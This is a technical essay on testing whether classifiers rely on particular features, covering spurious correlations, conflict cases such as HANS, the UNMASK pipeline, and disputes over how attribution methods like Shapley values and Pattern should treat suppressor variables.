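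The right-hand side is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Any classifier with a higher expected accuracy must therefore rely on $A$. The proof doesn't use the correlation between $A$ and the label, which may be zero, as in XOR.

The other features have to be independent of the label jointly, not just one by one. If $R$ contains two bits whose XOR is the label, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy without $A$, even though neither bit is informative by itself.

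The result also doesn't show that the classifier ignores the other features. In the suppressor example, feature 2 is independent of the label, so 97% accuracy proves that the classifier relies on feature 1. But the classifier must also rely on feature 2, because no classifier can exceed 87% with feature 1 alone. In general, if no classifier can exceed some accuracy $p^*$ without a feature, any classifier that exceeds $p^*$ must rely on that feature.

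Researchers can create this situation on purpose. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) describes a procedure that keeps each label in a two-class dataset with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original contents of the images then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. The procedure then adds a mark, such as a watermark, to images according to their new labels. If $r=0.8$, a classifier with an expected accuracy of 90% must rely on the mark. In one experiment, the researchers set $r=0.5$, altered only the images in the positive class, for instance by blurring part of the image or adding a watermark, and trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds. About 70% of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy on test images, so those networks must have relied on the alterations.

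With a small test set, a classifier might exceed the limit by luck. If the limit is 50%, a classifier that ignores the mark gets at least 60 of 100 test images right about 3% of the time, and at least 120 of 200 about 0.3% of the time. Even a conclusive result leaves some doubt about which part of the image the classifier uses. Zhou and colleagues point out that if positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a classifier could use only the top edge and treat a missing watermark there as evidence for the negative class.

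### Learners that choose features by association

Decision trees link association and use more directly, because algorithms like ID3 split first on the feature most strongly associated with the label in the training data, even if the tree could classify the data without it.

John and colleagues designed a dataset called CorrAL to show how this can go wrong. It has six yes/no features, and the label is

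$$(A_0\wedge A_1)\vee(B_0\wedge B_1),$$

meaning that it is "yes" if both $A$ features are "yes" or both $B$ features are. The fifth feature is random. The sixth matches the label 75% of the time, but is superfluous because the first four determine the label completely.

Each of the four real features matches the label 68.75% of the time. When $A_0$ is "no", the label is "no" unless both $B$ features are "yes", so $A_0$ matches the label 75% of the time. When $A_0$ is "yes", the label is "yes" unless $A_1$ is "no" and at least one $B$ feature is "no", so $A_0$ matches the label $1-\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=62.5\%$ of the time. The average of the two cases is 68.75%, and by symmetry it is the same for the other three features. The superfluous feature matches the label more often, so the tree splits on it first.

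This split wastes data. Kohavi and John's training set has 32 examples, or about two for each combination of the four real features. After the first split, each branch has only about one example per combination, and the tree then splits on the random feature. The tree-building program C4.5 had an error of 18.8% on this dataset. Backward elimination reduced the error to zero, but forward selection got stuck at 25% because, once it had chosen the superfluous feature, adding any other single feature didn't help.

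Association can be strong evidence of use when the algorithm selects features by association, but we still need to check the finished tree. When Kohavi and John ran C4.5 with its ordinary pruning turned off, the feature with the strongest association made a bad first split and determined how the tree grew. A clean-up step then replaced that split with one of the branches below it, and the resulting tree classified every test example correctly.

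A greedy tree can also use a feature that is uncorrelated with the label in the full dataset. Suppose the label is $x_1+x_1x_2$, where each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. Then $x_2$ is uncorrelated with the label. But once the tree has split on $x_1$, the label is $1+x_2$ in one branch and $-1-x_2$ in the other, so the tree can easily find $x_2$. If the label is instead $x_1x_2$, which is XOR, neither feature alone helps predict it, so the tree has no basis for choosing its first split.

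A function has the *merged-staircase property* if we can order its products of features so that each product introduces at most one new feature. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) shows that, for balanced and independent yes/no features, this property almost completely determines whether the greedy tree-building algorithm CART can learn a function when there are many irrelevant features. Trees fitted by searching over all splits jointly don't need the property, but that search takes far more computation. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that the same property is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer neural networks to learn functions of a few features by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. These results make correlation somewhat better evidence than the two conditions suggest, because learners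 have difficulty finding features that are informative only in combination.

### The dispute over single words

Language researchers disagree about what a correlation between a word and a label means. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language understanding tasks, all correlations between single features and labels are spurious. The word "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not classify a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if knowing any single feature leaves all labels equally likely. They accept that most real reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and that a system built only to sort reviews can benefit from that correlation. But they worry that such a system could score well without understanding how sentences express sentiment.

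They also model how people introduce these correlations when they write examples. Suppose that two labels are equally common, and that a writer who has put a certain word into an example with label 0 discards the example with probability $r$ and starts again. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with label 1 is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+(1-r)/2}=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r=0.1$, this is 52.6%. To detect such biases, they compute

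$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias. Since $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, even a tiny bias becomes significant in a large enough dataset. After a Bonferroni correction for the 28,000 different words in SNLI, the threshold is about 5. In the two-label example, a word with $r=0.5$ would reach it after about 225 occurrences, and a word with $r=0.1$ after about 9,000. The test therefore flags many common words with weak correlations. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest scores for "neutral", and "there" has the highest for "entailment".

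Gardner and colleagues then checked whether models respond to the flagged words. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word alone to a trained model as the premise or the hypothesis, leaving the other sentence empty. A model trained on SNLI assigned the label a higher average probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for "entailment", 7.9 for "neutral" and 12.5 for "contradiction". In a model trained on RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference for "entailment" was 2.2 points.

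This is evidence about the models as well as the data, but it is averaged over 50 words, so it doesn't show that a model relies on any particular word. The inputs are also very unnatural. Gardner and colleagues chose them because swapping words in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense, and they acknowledge that models may treat the same words differently in context.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy grammar in which every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious" or "the sushi wasn't disappointing". The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, the subject is correlated with the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the correct label.

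The verb phrase and the adjective, by contrast, can affect the sentiment without being correlated with it. Suppose that half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. Then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" is correlated with the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it, as in XOR. If people instead negate only 10% of their sentences, whatever the sentiment, "delicious" becomes a strong clue even if no reviewer is biased, because 90% of positive sentences and only 10% of negative ones contain a positive adjective. Eisenstein concludes that features will almost always be correlated with labels, and that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

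Eisenstein's argument concerns whether changing a word changes the correct label, but a classifier relies on a word if changing it changes the classifier's prediction. These are equivalent for a classifier that correctly labels every sentence the grammar can produce. A less accurate classifier's prediction might change when "pizza" is changed, or stay the same when "wasn't" is changed, and we can't tell which from the toy grammar.

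*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to separate these cases. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a good classifier should use it together with its context. On this view, evidence that a model uses "not" doesn't show that the model is flawed.

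One proposed remedy is to balance the data until the correlations disappear. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show its limits with four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no word is correlated with the sentiment. But a model could memorise the pairs and then misclassify "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would remove that clue, but it would also remove what a model needs to learn XOR. If we balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, nothing remains to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are worth learning, because readers need default assumptions when a text leaves things out. For example, readers assume that people are usually happy to receive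 a gift.

Balancing also doesn't stop a classifier from using a word. Any classifier that labels all four phrases correctly relies on "not", because replacing it with "very" reverses the label.

### Comparing the direct tests

A correlation between a feature and the model's outputs on new data is not enough to show that the model uses the feature. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a set-up designed to expose methods that rely on this correlation. Feature A predicts the label perfectly in both the training and the test data. Feature B has a correlation of −0.8 with the label in training and about +0.6 in the test data. A model that uses only A gives outputs that correlate with B at about +0.6 on the test data, so a correlation-based method would wrongly conclude that the model uses B. If the model had learned to use B, it would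 count B against the positive label, and the method could get the direction wrong.

Direct tests avoid this problem, but each can produce false alarms and misses:

| Test | Possible reason for a false alarm | Possible reason for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on conflict cases | The cases are harder in some other way | The model has memorised them |
| Editing the feature | The edit changes something else too | Another feature has the same effect, or effects in opposite directions cancel out |
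| Shuffling or blanking the feature | The new inputs don't resemble the training data | Another feature has the same effect |
| Retraining without the feature | The new training run finds a poor solution | Another feature takes its place |

**Conflict cases.** HANS is a set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. It tests whether a model predicts "entailment" just because the words overlap. Joshi and colleagues compared it with ordinary MNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. On pairs whose correct answer was not "entailment", the models had these accuracies:

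| Model | HANS | High-overlap MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

The HANS results suggest that RoBERTa-large relies heavily on overlap, while the MNLI results suggest that it hardly does. One likely reason is that HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "probably". Such differences are hard to avoid because changing the correct answer while keeping the overlap requires changing something else in the sentences. The 2 × 2 grid of language and content has a similar weakness, though there the classifier only has to recognise features it has already seen.

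Editing a feature and checking whether the prediction changes comes closest to the definition of reliance. If the feature is irrelevant, such as a director's name, the prediction should stay the same, so the result is easy to interpret. Joshi and colleagues explain that editing a word like "not" should often change the prediction, so a change shows that the model uses the word but not that it uses it badly. To find out whether the model relies on "not" alone, a researcher has to keep the word and change its context, which brings back the problem with conflict cases.

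**Ablation and retraining.** Removing features one at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two detectors senses smoke. When both do, disconnecting one changes nothing, so the test would wrongly conclude that the first detector it disconnects is useless. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to tests that remove features in order of their supposed importance. Examples in which only one detector senses smoke, or a test that disconnects both, would reveal the alarm's dependence on the detectors.

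They also object that retraining can miss a feature the original model uses, as in the example of two identical features. A drop in accuracy is more informative, because retraining estimates the highest accuracy possible without the feature, and any model that exceeds this limit must rely on the feature. But the estimate may be too low, because a poor result after retraining doesn't prove that no better classifier exists. In the parity experiment, ID3 was no better than guessing even with all the relevant bits.

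Any of these tests can mislead if researchers report only an average. Flipping one input bit of XOR raises the output in half of the cases and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, so the average change is zero. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports a less extreme case from a task in which a language model must identify which of two people receives something. An intervention on one of the model's internal features seemed to matter across the dataset, but the feature was active only in sentences with one order of names. In another experiment, an intervention meant to push a model towards certain answers worked on average but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the examples. The author recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. Separate results for each subgroup would be even more informative, if researchers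 choose the subgroups before they see the results.

A related question is whether the features a model relies on cause the outcome, and data from several places can help answer it. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, compare a trained model's sensitivity to each feature across settings such as hospitals. If the hospitals differ mainly in the average values of the spurious features, sensitivity to the causal features should stay constant, while sensitivity to the spurious ones should vary. They prove that this identifies the causal features exactly in a linear model with at least three suitably different settings. On bicycle-hire data, the method found six of the eight causal features. The assumption about how the settings differ is strong, and a user would need outside knowledge to justify it.

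### From 625 patterns to six

UNMASK, a pipeline Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, combines several of these steps. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the pipeline tests each pattern's association with each label in one part of the data and repeats the test in another. It then groups patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

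The next two steps use the trained classifier. The first is the screen described earlier, which looks for errors on conflict cases in the training data. In the second, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model checks the result. A pattern passes this causal check if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by an average of at least 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

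The researchers applied the pipeline to MNLI and to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not:

| Patterns remaining | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by GPT-4o | 625 | 1,695 |
| After removing similar descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| After checking the code | 301 | 418 |
| After merging patterns that match the same examples | 172 | 223 |
| After the association tests and the choice of the top ten | 10 | 10 |
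| After screening (BERT / RoBERTa) | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| After the causal check (BERT / RoBERTa) | 9 / 6 | 10 / 10 |

The pipeline keeps only ten patterns however many pass, so the drop from 172 to 10 doesn't mean that the other 162 had no association with a label. On MNLI, the screen removed nothing, so errors on conflict cases would have suggested that RoBERTa used all ten patterns, even though it failed the causal check for four. On CivilComments, all ten patterns passed for both models, but the edits often removed several patterns together. When the edits removed only one, BERT no longer passed for interjections.

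The pattern with the highest odds ratio on MNLI (10.01), a word like "always" in the premise and a word like "never" in the hypothesis, failed the test for both models. This result is only weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that a strong association doesn't guarantee use, although the conclusion is true in general. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negation in the hypothesis, which passed. The main difference is that the researchers had 421 edited examples for negation and only 27 for the other pattern. They estimate that a test this small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. The three other patterns that failed for RoBERTa are better evidence because their average effects were below 3 points, though each was tested on only 47 to 78 examples.

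The test also depends on edits that preserve the label. A human reviewer checked 50 edited MNLI pairs and judged that 45 had clearly kept their correct label. In the other five, the edit had softened the meaning, for instance by replacing "never" with "rarely". If such an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a model that relies on the sentence's meaning should become less confident in "contradiction", and this drop would look like reliance on the pattern. If one edit in ten had this effect, it could lower average confidence by up to 10 points, which is as large as most of the measured effects for contradiction. This probably doesn't explain the three patterns that only BERT used, because RoBERTa, the more accurate model, received the same edits and its confidence barely changed.

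The result of a causal check depends on the edit it uses. In the film review datasets IMDB and SST-2, the pipeline selected patterns such as the presence of "stupid", "crap" or "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty patterns had enough examples for the causal check, and none passed. The average effects were 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 points on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because sentiment words express what the task is about and are not shortcuts. But the classifier may still use the word "terrible". The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they could replace "terrible" only with something equally negative. A classifier that responds strongly to negative words would give the same answer before and after such an edit. Replacing "terrible" with "terrific" would test whether the classifier responds to the word, but it would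 usually change the correct label too.

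## Should an explanation credit a feature that says nothing about the label?

Testing features one at a time to learn what a classifier uses is slow, so people often run an attribution method instead. These methods score each input feature's importance, either to the model as a whole or to a single prediction. Many of them give high scores to suppressors, which are features that have no association with the label but help a classifier remove noise from another feature. Some researchers consider this an error that makes the scores unfit for most of their uses. Others reply that an explanation of the classifier should mention the suppressor because the classifier depends on it.

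### How attribution methods score features

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when a feature changes slightly. In a linear model it equals the feature's weight. LIME creates many randomly changed copies of one input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them, in which the copies most similar to the original count more. The weights of this linear model are the scores. Permutation importance is the rise in the model's error after shuffling a feature's values across examples.

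Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an attribution method, the players are the features, and the value $v(S)$ of a set of features is the output we would expect from the model if we knew only those features. With two features, the Shapley value of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big].$$

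With two features, the Shapley value of feature 1 is the average of what it adds by itself and what it adds once we know feature 2. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should get credit only if it is informative about the label. They say that an attribution method has the *statistical association property* if every significantly non-zero score belongs to a feature that is associated with the label:

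$$e_j\neq0\;\Rightarrow\;X_j\not\perp Y.$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The converse is not required, so a method may give a score of zero to a feature associated with the label. The idea goes back to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which also used suppressors to dispute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret.

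Haufe and colleagues argue that the main uses of attribution scores all require the scores to credit only features associated with the label. A radiologist checking a model, for example, may reject it after learning that its cancer diagnosis depends on an area with no known link to cancer, even if the model uses that area only to correct for noise elsewhere in the image. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a similar case with watermarks on photographs. If a watermark is equally common in both classes, a model may learn to subtract it from the pixels it covers. Models trained on such photographs were just as accurate on photographs without a watermark, so correcting them would be unnecessary and could make them worse.

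Scientists also use the scores to look for new associations, such as genes that might be involved in a disease. If a suppressor can get a high score, some follow-up experiments will test genes that have nothing to do with the disease. People use the scores to choose interventions, too. A hospital might decide which treatments to change by looking at which features raise a model's prediction of death, but changing a suppressor would alter only the prediction.

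Their example of a protected attribute is harder to judge. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex or race, it may be using information the attribute carries about work performance, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another feature. Suppose two groups are equally good at a job, but one scores five points higher on the entrance test because its members had more coaching. A model that subtracts five points from that group's scores gives a large weight to group membership, and its predictions are the same on average for both groups. An auditor who saw the weight and deleted the column would give the coached group back its five-point advantage.

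The auditor may still have a reason to object, because the model gives different predictions to two applicants with the same test score when they belong to different groups. This may count as disparate treatment in law, and a method that gave group membership a score of zero would hide it. The auditor needs to know both that the model relies on group membership and that it does so to cancel a difference in test scores.

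### What the methods give a suppressor

Wilming and colleagues calculated the scores for the earlier two-feature example, in which feature 1 is the label plus noise and feature 2 contains only noise related to feature 1's noise. They scale the best classifier's weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives $w_1=0.703$ and $w_2=-0.711$. These weights are also the gradients, so the gradient method gives feature 2, the suppressor, slightly more importance than feature 1. LIME's scores are approximately proportional to the same weights.

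For permutation importance, they measure the squared difference between the label (−1 or +1) and the classifier's score. Before any shuffling it averages 0.23. The noise in the score has variance

$$w_1^2s_1^2+w_2^2s_2^2+2w_1w_2\,c\,s_1s_2,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features and $c$ is their correlation. The last term is negative, because the classifier subtracts one noise from the other. Shuffling feature 2 breaks the link between the two noises, so the last term disappears and the error rises by

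$$-2w_1w_2\,c\,s_1s_2=2\times0.703\times0.711\times0.8\times0.894\times0.707\approx0.51.$$

Shuffling feature 1 breaks the same link, which again raises the error by 0.51. It also breaks the link between feature 1 and the label, which raises the error by another $2w_1\approx1.41$. The permutation importance of feature 1 is therefore about 1.91.

The ratio of these two scores doesn't mean much, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes the scores but not the classifications. With the earlier section's weights of 1 and −1.012, the scores would be 3.02 and 1.02. But the suppressor's score is positive on any scale, which is enough to violate the property.

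Researchers often check an attribution method by removing the features it ranks highly and seeing whether the model gets worse. They call this a test of faithfulness. In a linear model, one version of the test, pixel flipping, amounts to setting a feature's weight to zero. This raises the error by 1.02 for feature 1 and by 0.25 for feature 2. The suppressor's figure is exactly half its permutation importance because removing the feature leaves in place the noise it used to cancel, while shuffling also adds an equal amount of new noise.

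A method that credits the suppressor will therefore pass a faithfulness test. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such tests can't show whether an explanation is correct, because they have the same limitation as the methods they test. People who think an explanation should describe the model will draw the opposite conclusion, because the test has identified a feature the model depends on.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (suppressor) |
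|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

Other popular methods also credit the suppressor. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. In a linear model, it gives feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$, where $x'_j$ is the baseline value. (Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared values, but this doesn't affect their conclusion.) A counterfactual explanation reports the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. For an input with $X_1=0.5$ and $X_2=1$, which the classifier labels −1, the nearest point on the boundary is about (0.75, 0.74). The counterfactual changes both features by almost the same amount, though changing feature 2 in the world would not change the label.

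### Why the Pattern method gives zero

The last row of the table comes from a method that Haufe and other colleagues proposed in their neuroimaging paper on the weights of linear models. A weight shows how much a feature contributes to the output. The Pattern method asks instead how much of the output is visible in the feature, and measures this by their covariance:

$$a_j=\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,\,w_1X_1+w_2X_2).$$

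For feature 2, this is the covariance that came to zero in the earlier section, because the subtraction removes everything in feature 1 that varies with feature 2. For feature 1 it is 0.91. (The formula in Wilming and colleagues' paper gives 0.20, because it covers only the variation within a class.)

The zero depends on how well the model has learned to correct for noise. If a penalty on large weights left the model with weights of 1 and −0.5, the model would subtract too little of feature 2, and the covariance between feature 2 and the output would be $0.506-0.5\times0.5\approx0.26$. The Pattern method would then credit feature 2, even though it is still independent of the label. The method measures association with the model's output, which matches association with the label only if the model is good enough.

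A pattern score can also credit a feature that the model ignores. In the example where two yes/no features always agree and the model computes $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, both features have the same covariance with the output, so they get the same score. Pattern scores are useful for finding where a signal appears, such as in a particular part of the brain, but they don't show which inputs the model uses.

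### The case for crediting suppressors

Janzing and colleagues treat a trained model as a causal system in which the inputs cause the output. On this view, an explanation should identify the inputs that would change the output if someone changed them. These include the suppressor, because changing it alone can reverse the prediction.

The *sensitivity* axiom, which Haufe and colleagues also discuss, states this view precisely. If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and get different predictions, the axiom requires a non-zero score for that feature. It also requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. In the suppressor example, the first requirement means that feature 2 must have a non-zero score, but the statistical association property does not allow one. No attribution method can satisfy both, so better algorithms will not end this dispute.

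The property also makes the right explanation depend on something outside the classifier, since a trained classifier never receives the label. If a hospital used the classifier on a new group of patients in whom feature 2 happened to be associated with the disease, feature 2 would become eligible for credit, though the classifier had not changed. Haufe and colleagues would reply that a model's weights can't be understood apart from the data. The same weights that cancel noise when two features are correlated would combine two pieces of evidence if the features were independent and both informative. This is a good reason to report what a feature does for the model, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to leave the feature out.

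Debugging often requires an explanation that credits the suppressor too, even though debugging is supposedly one of the purposes that need the property. Suppose the two features are readings from two sensors, and the second sensor breaks and always reports 1. The classifier's accuracy would fall from 97% to 74%. An engineer whose explanation gave feature 2 a score of zero would have no reason to monitor that sensor. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may want a list of all the features a model uses, for instance to delete the rest. They add that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators.

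### True to the model or true to the data?

Much of this debate concerns how to calculate Shapley values. Calculating $v(S)$ requires filling in values for the features outside $S$. For *interventional* Shapley values, these come from the features' overall distribution, while for *observational* Shapley values, they come from their distribution given the values of the features in $S$. The two versions are the same if the features are independent.

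In the example with two identical features, the model's output for the input (1, 1) is 1 and its average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the features. The interventional version gives all of it to $x_1$. The observational version gives 0.25 to each feature, because anyone who knows $x_2$ also knows $x_1$ and can predict the output. Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake to credit $x_2$, since the function doesn't contain it. SHAP's designers had proposed the observational version and used the interventional one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one, and that attempts to bring it closer to the observational version make it worse.

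Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both versions and say that the choice depends on the application. They start with loans. Using records from a lending website, they trained a linear model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was close to inevitable. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is

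$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the model's score falls when the feature is set to its average. The experiment also measured only the model's prediction, not whether an applicant with those changes would repay the loan.

In their other application, from biology, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukemia, picked 40 genes at random and computed an artificial drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise. Then they trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to put weight on only one feature from a correlated group. Observational values identified more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they gave some credit to genes that the model didn't use but that were correlated with genes it did use. But interventional values did about as well when computed for a different kind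 of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting this model took seconds, while calculating the observational values took six hours.

Observational values can even credit a feature the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it got some of the credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. They suggest this could help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute, but add that a simple correlation analysis could do the same.

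It would be natural to expect the version that is "true to the data" to give the suppressor zero. Wilming and colleagues show that it doesn't. Take the input $X_1=0.5$, $X_2=1$ again, with weights of 1 and −1.012, so that the score is −0.51. If we know only feature 2, the expected score is zero. If we know only feature 1, it is 0.53. The observational values are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.53)+\tfrac12(-0.51)\approx0.01,\qquad\phi_2=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(-0.51-0.53)\approx-0.52.$$

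The interventional values are 0.50 and −1.01. For this input, the observational version gives almost all the credit to the feature that is independent of the label. Respecting correlations between features is therefore a different goal from crediting only features associated with the label. People who ask for explanations "true to the data" may mean either.

The methods measure different things, as the table below shows. In its last column, the feature is a copy of an informative feature, and the model ignores the copy.

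| Question | Method that answers it | Suppressor | Ignored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output change if someone edited this input? | Interventional Shapley values, gradient, permutation importance | credit | no credit |
| Does this feature, alone or with others, help predict the output? | Observational Shapley values | credit | credit |
| Does this feature by itself vary with the output? | Pattern | no credit if the model corrects fully | credit |
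| Is this feature by itself associated with the label? | Any measure of association, with no model needed | no credit | credit |

None of these methods shows whether changing a feature in the world would change the outcome. A feature may be associated with the label because of a confounder, so the statistical association property rules out only some of the features that would be bad targets for an intervention.

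If the question is what a classifier uses, the top row is relevant and a suppressor deserves credit. But Haufe and colleagues are probably right that many people take a high score to mean that the feature is associated with the label. Reporting each feature's association with the label next to its interventional score would prevent most of these misreadings, because a suppressor would visibly have a high score and no association.

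Researchers have not settled on one version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. It describes interventional values as crediting only the features the model uses, and calculates both versions on US census data to compare them.

### Methods that try to remove suppressors

The Pattern method gives one score per feature for a whole linear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it to single predictions of any model. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model around one input, such as one from LIME. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and calculates the covariance between each feature and the approximation's output. They use this output instead of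 the true label because covariance with the label would describe the task rather than the model.

They illustrate it with two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance, $d$:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d.$$

The label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, a continuous version of XOR, and $x_3$ is a suppressor. The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. At a point where $s_1=2$ and $s_2=-1$, the gradient of this product is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor gets the highest score. But the linear approximation $-x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ equals $-s_1+2s_2$, because the disturbance cancels out. The approximation therefore has no covariance with $x_3$, and the PatternLocal scores are in the ratio −1 : 2 : 0.

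That calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, while the method gives more weight to examples near the input, which changes how the features vary together. If the signals and the disturbance all have a variance of 1 and the weighting is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are in the ratio −1 : 3 : 2, so the suppressor still gets substantial credit. A wider neighbourhood brings its score closer to zero but makes the explanation less specific to the input. In a simulation of this example by Gjølbye and colleagues, the suppressor's score was almost zero.

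Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which the relevant shapes were known. It came closer to the known answer than the other attribution methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes could move and rotate. But when the shapes moved against a background of correlated noise, two simple edge-detection filters, which do not use the classifier at all, did as well or better. They also report physiologically plausible explanations for brain recordings of people imagining movements, but this is weak evidence because plausible explanations can be wrong.

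PatternLocal needs representative training data near every input it explains. It also needs features that mean the same thing in every example, which is reasonable for brain scans in a standard position but not for holiday photographs. The comparison also favoured PatternLocal somewhat. The researchers tuned each method's settings on a separate set of images to match the known answers, which people working with real data don't have. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and several rivals had none.

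In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) study generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature and sometimes one surface per pair of features. Many people therefore consider these models easy to read. But a suppressor's curve isn't flat. In the earlier example of age and blood pressure, the curve for age would slope downwards, because at a given blood pressure an older patient is less likely to have the disease. A reader could easily conclude that age protects against the disease. The paper's method, PatternGAM, scores a feature by the covariance between its curve and the model's total score. If the total no longer varies with age, the score for age is zero.

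Clark and colleagues found a classical suppressor in a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. They also found a "negative suppressor", a somewhat informative feature that the model used in the opposite direction, and a feature that predicts death by itself but isn't used by the model. PatternGAM credits such an unused feature, which suits someone studying mortality but would mislead someone auditing the model. PatternGAM works only for additive models.

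Another idea is to change the data before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether whitening, which transforms the features so that they no longer correlate, reduces the credit that suppressors get. But the explanation then applies to a model trained on the transformed features, not to one already trained on the original features.

### Breakfast and diabetes

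Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that no method can separate suppressors from other features reliably without knowing what causes what. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, whatever they eat.

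Suppose the reading is 135. If $C$ is 40, the probability of diabetes is 98%. If $C$ is 80, breakfast explains most of the high reading, and the probability is 7%. Observational Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, which makes it look as if eating more carbohydrate protects people from diabetes.

Martin and Haufe keep the Shapley formula but change what it means to know the other features. Let $S$ be the other features already taken into account, which they call the context. Ordinary Shapley values condition on the context. Their causal-context version, cc-Shapley, intervenes on it, and scores feature $X_j$ by

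$$E[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)]-E[Y\mid do(S)].$$

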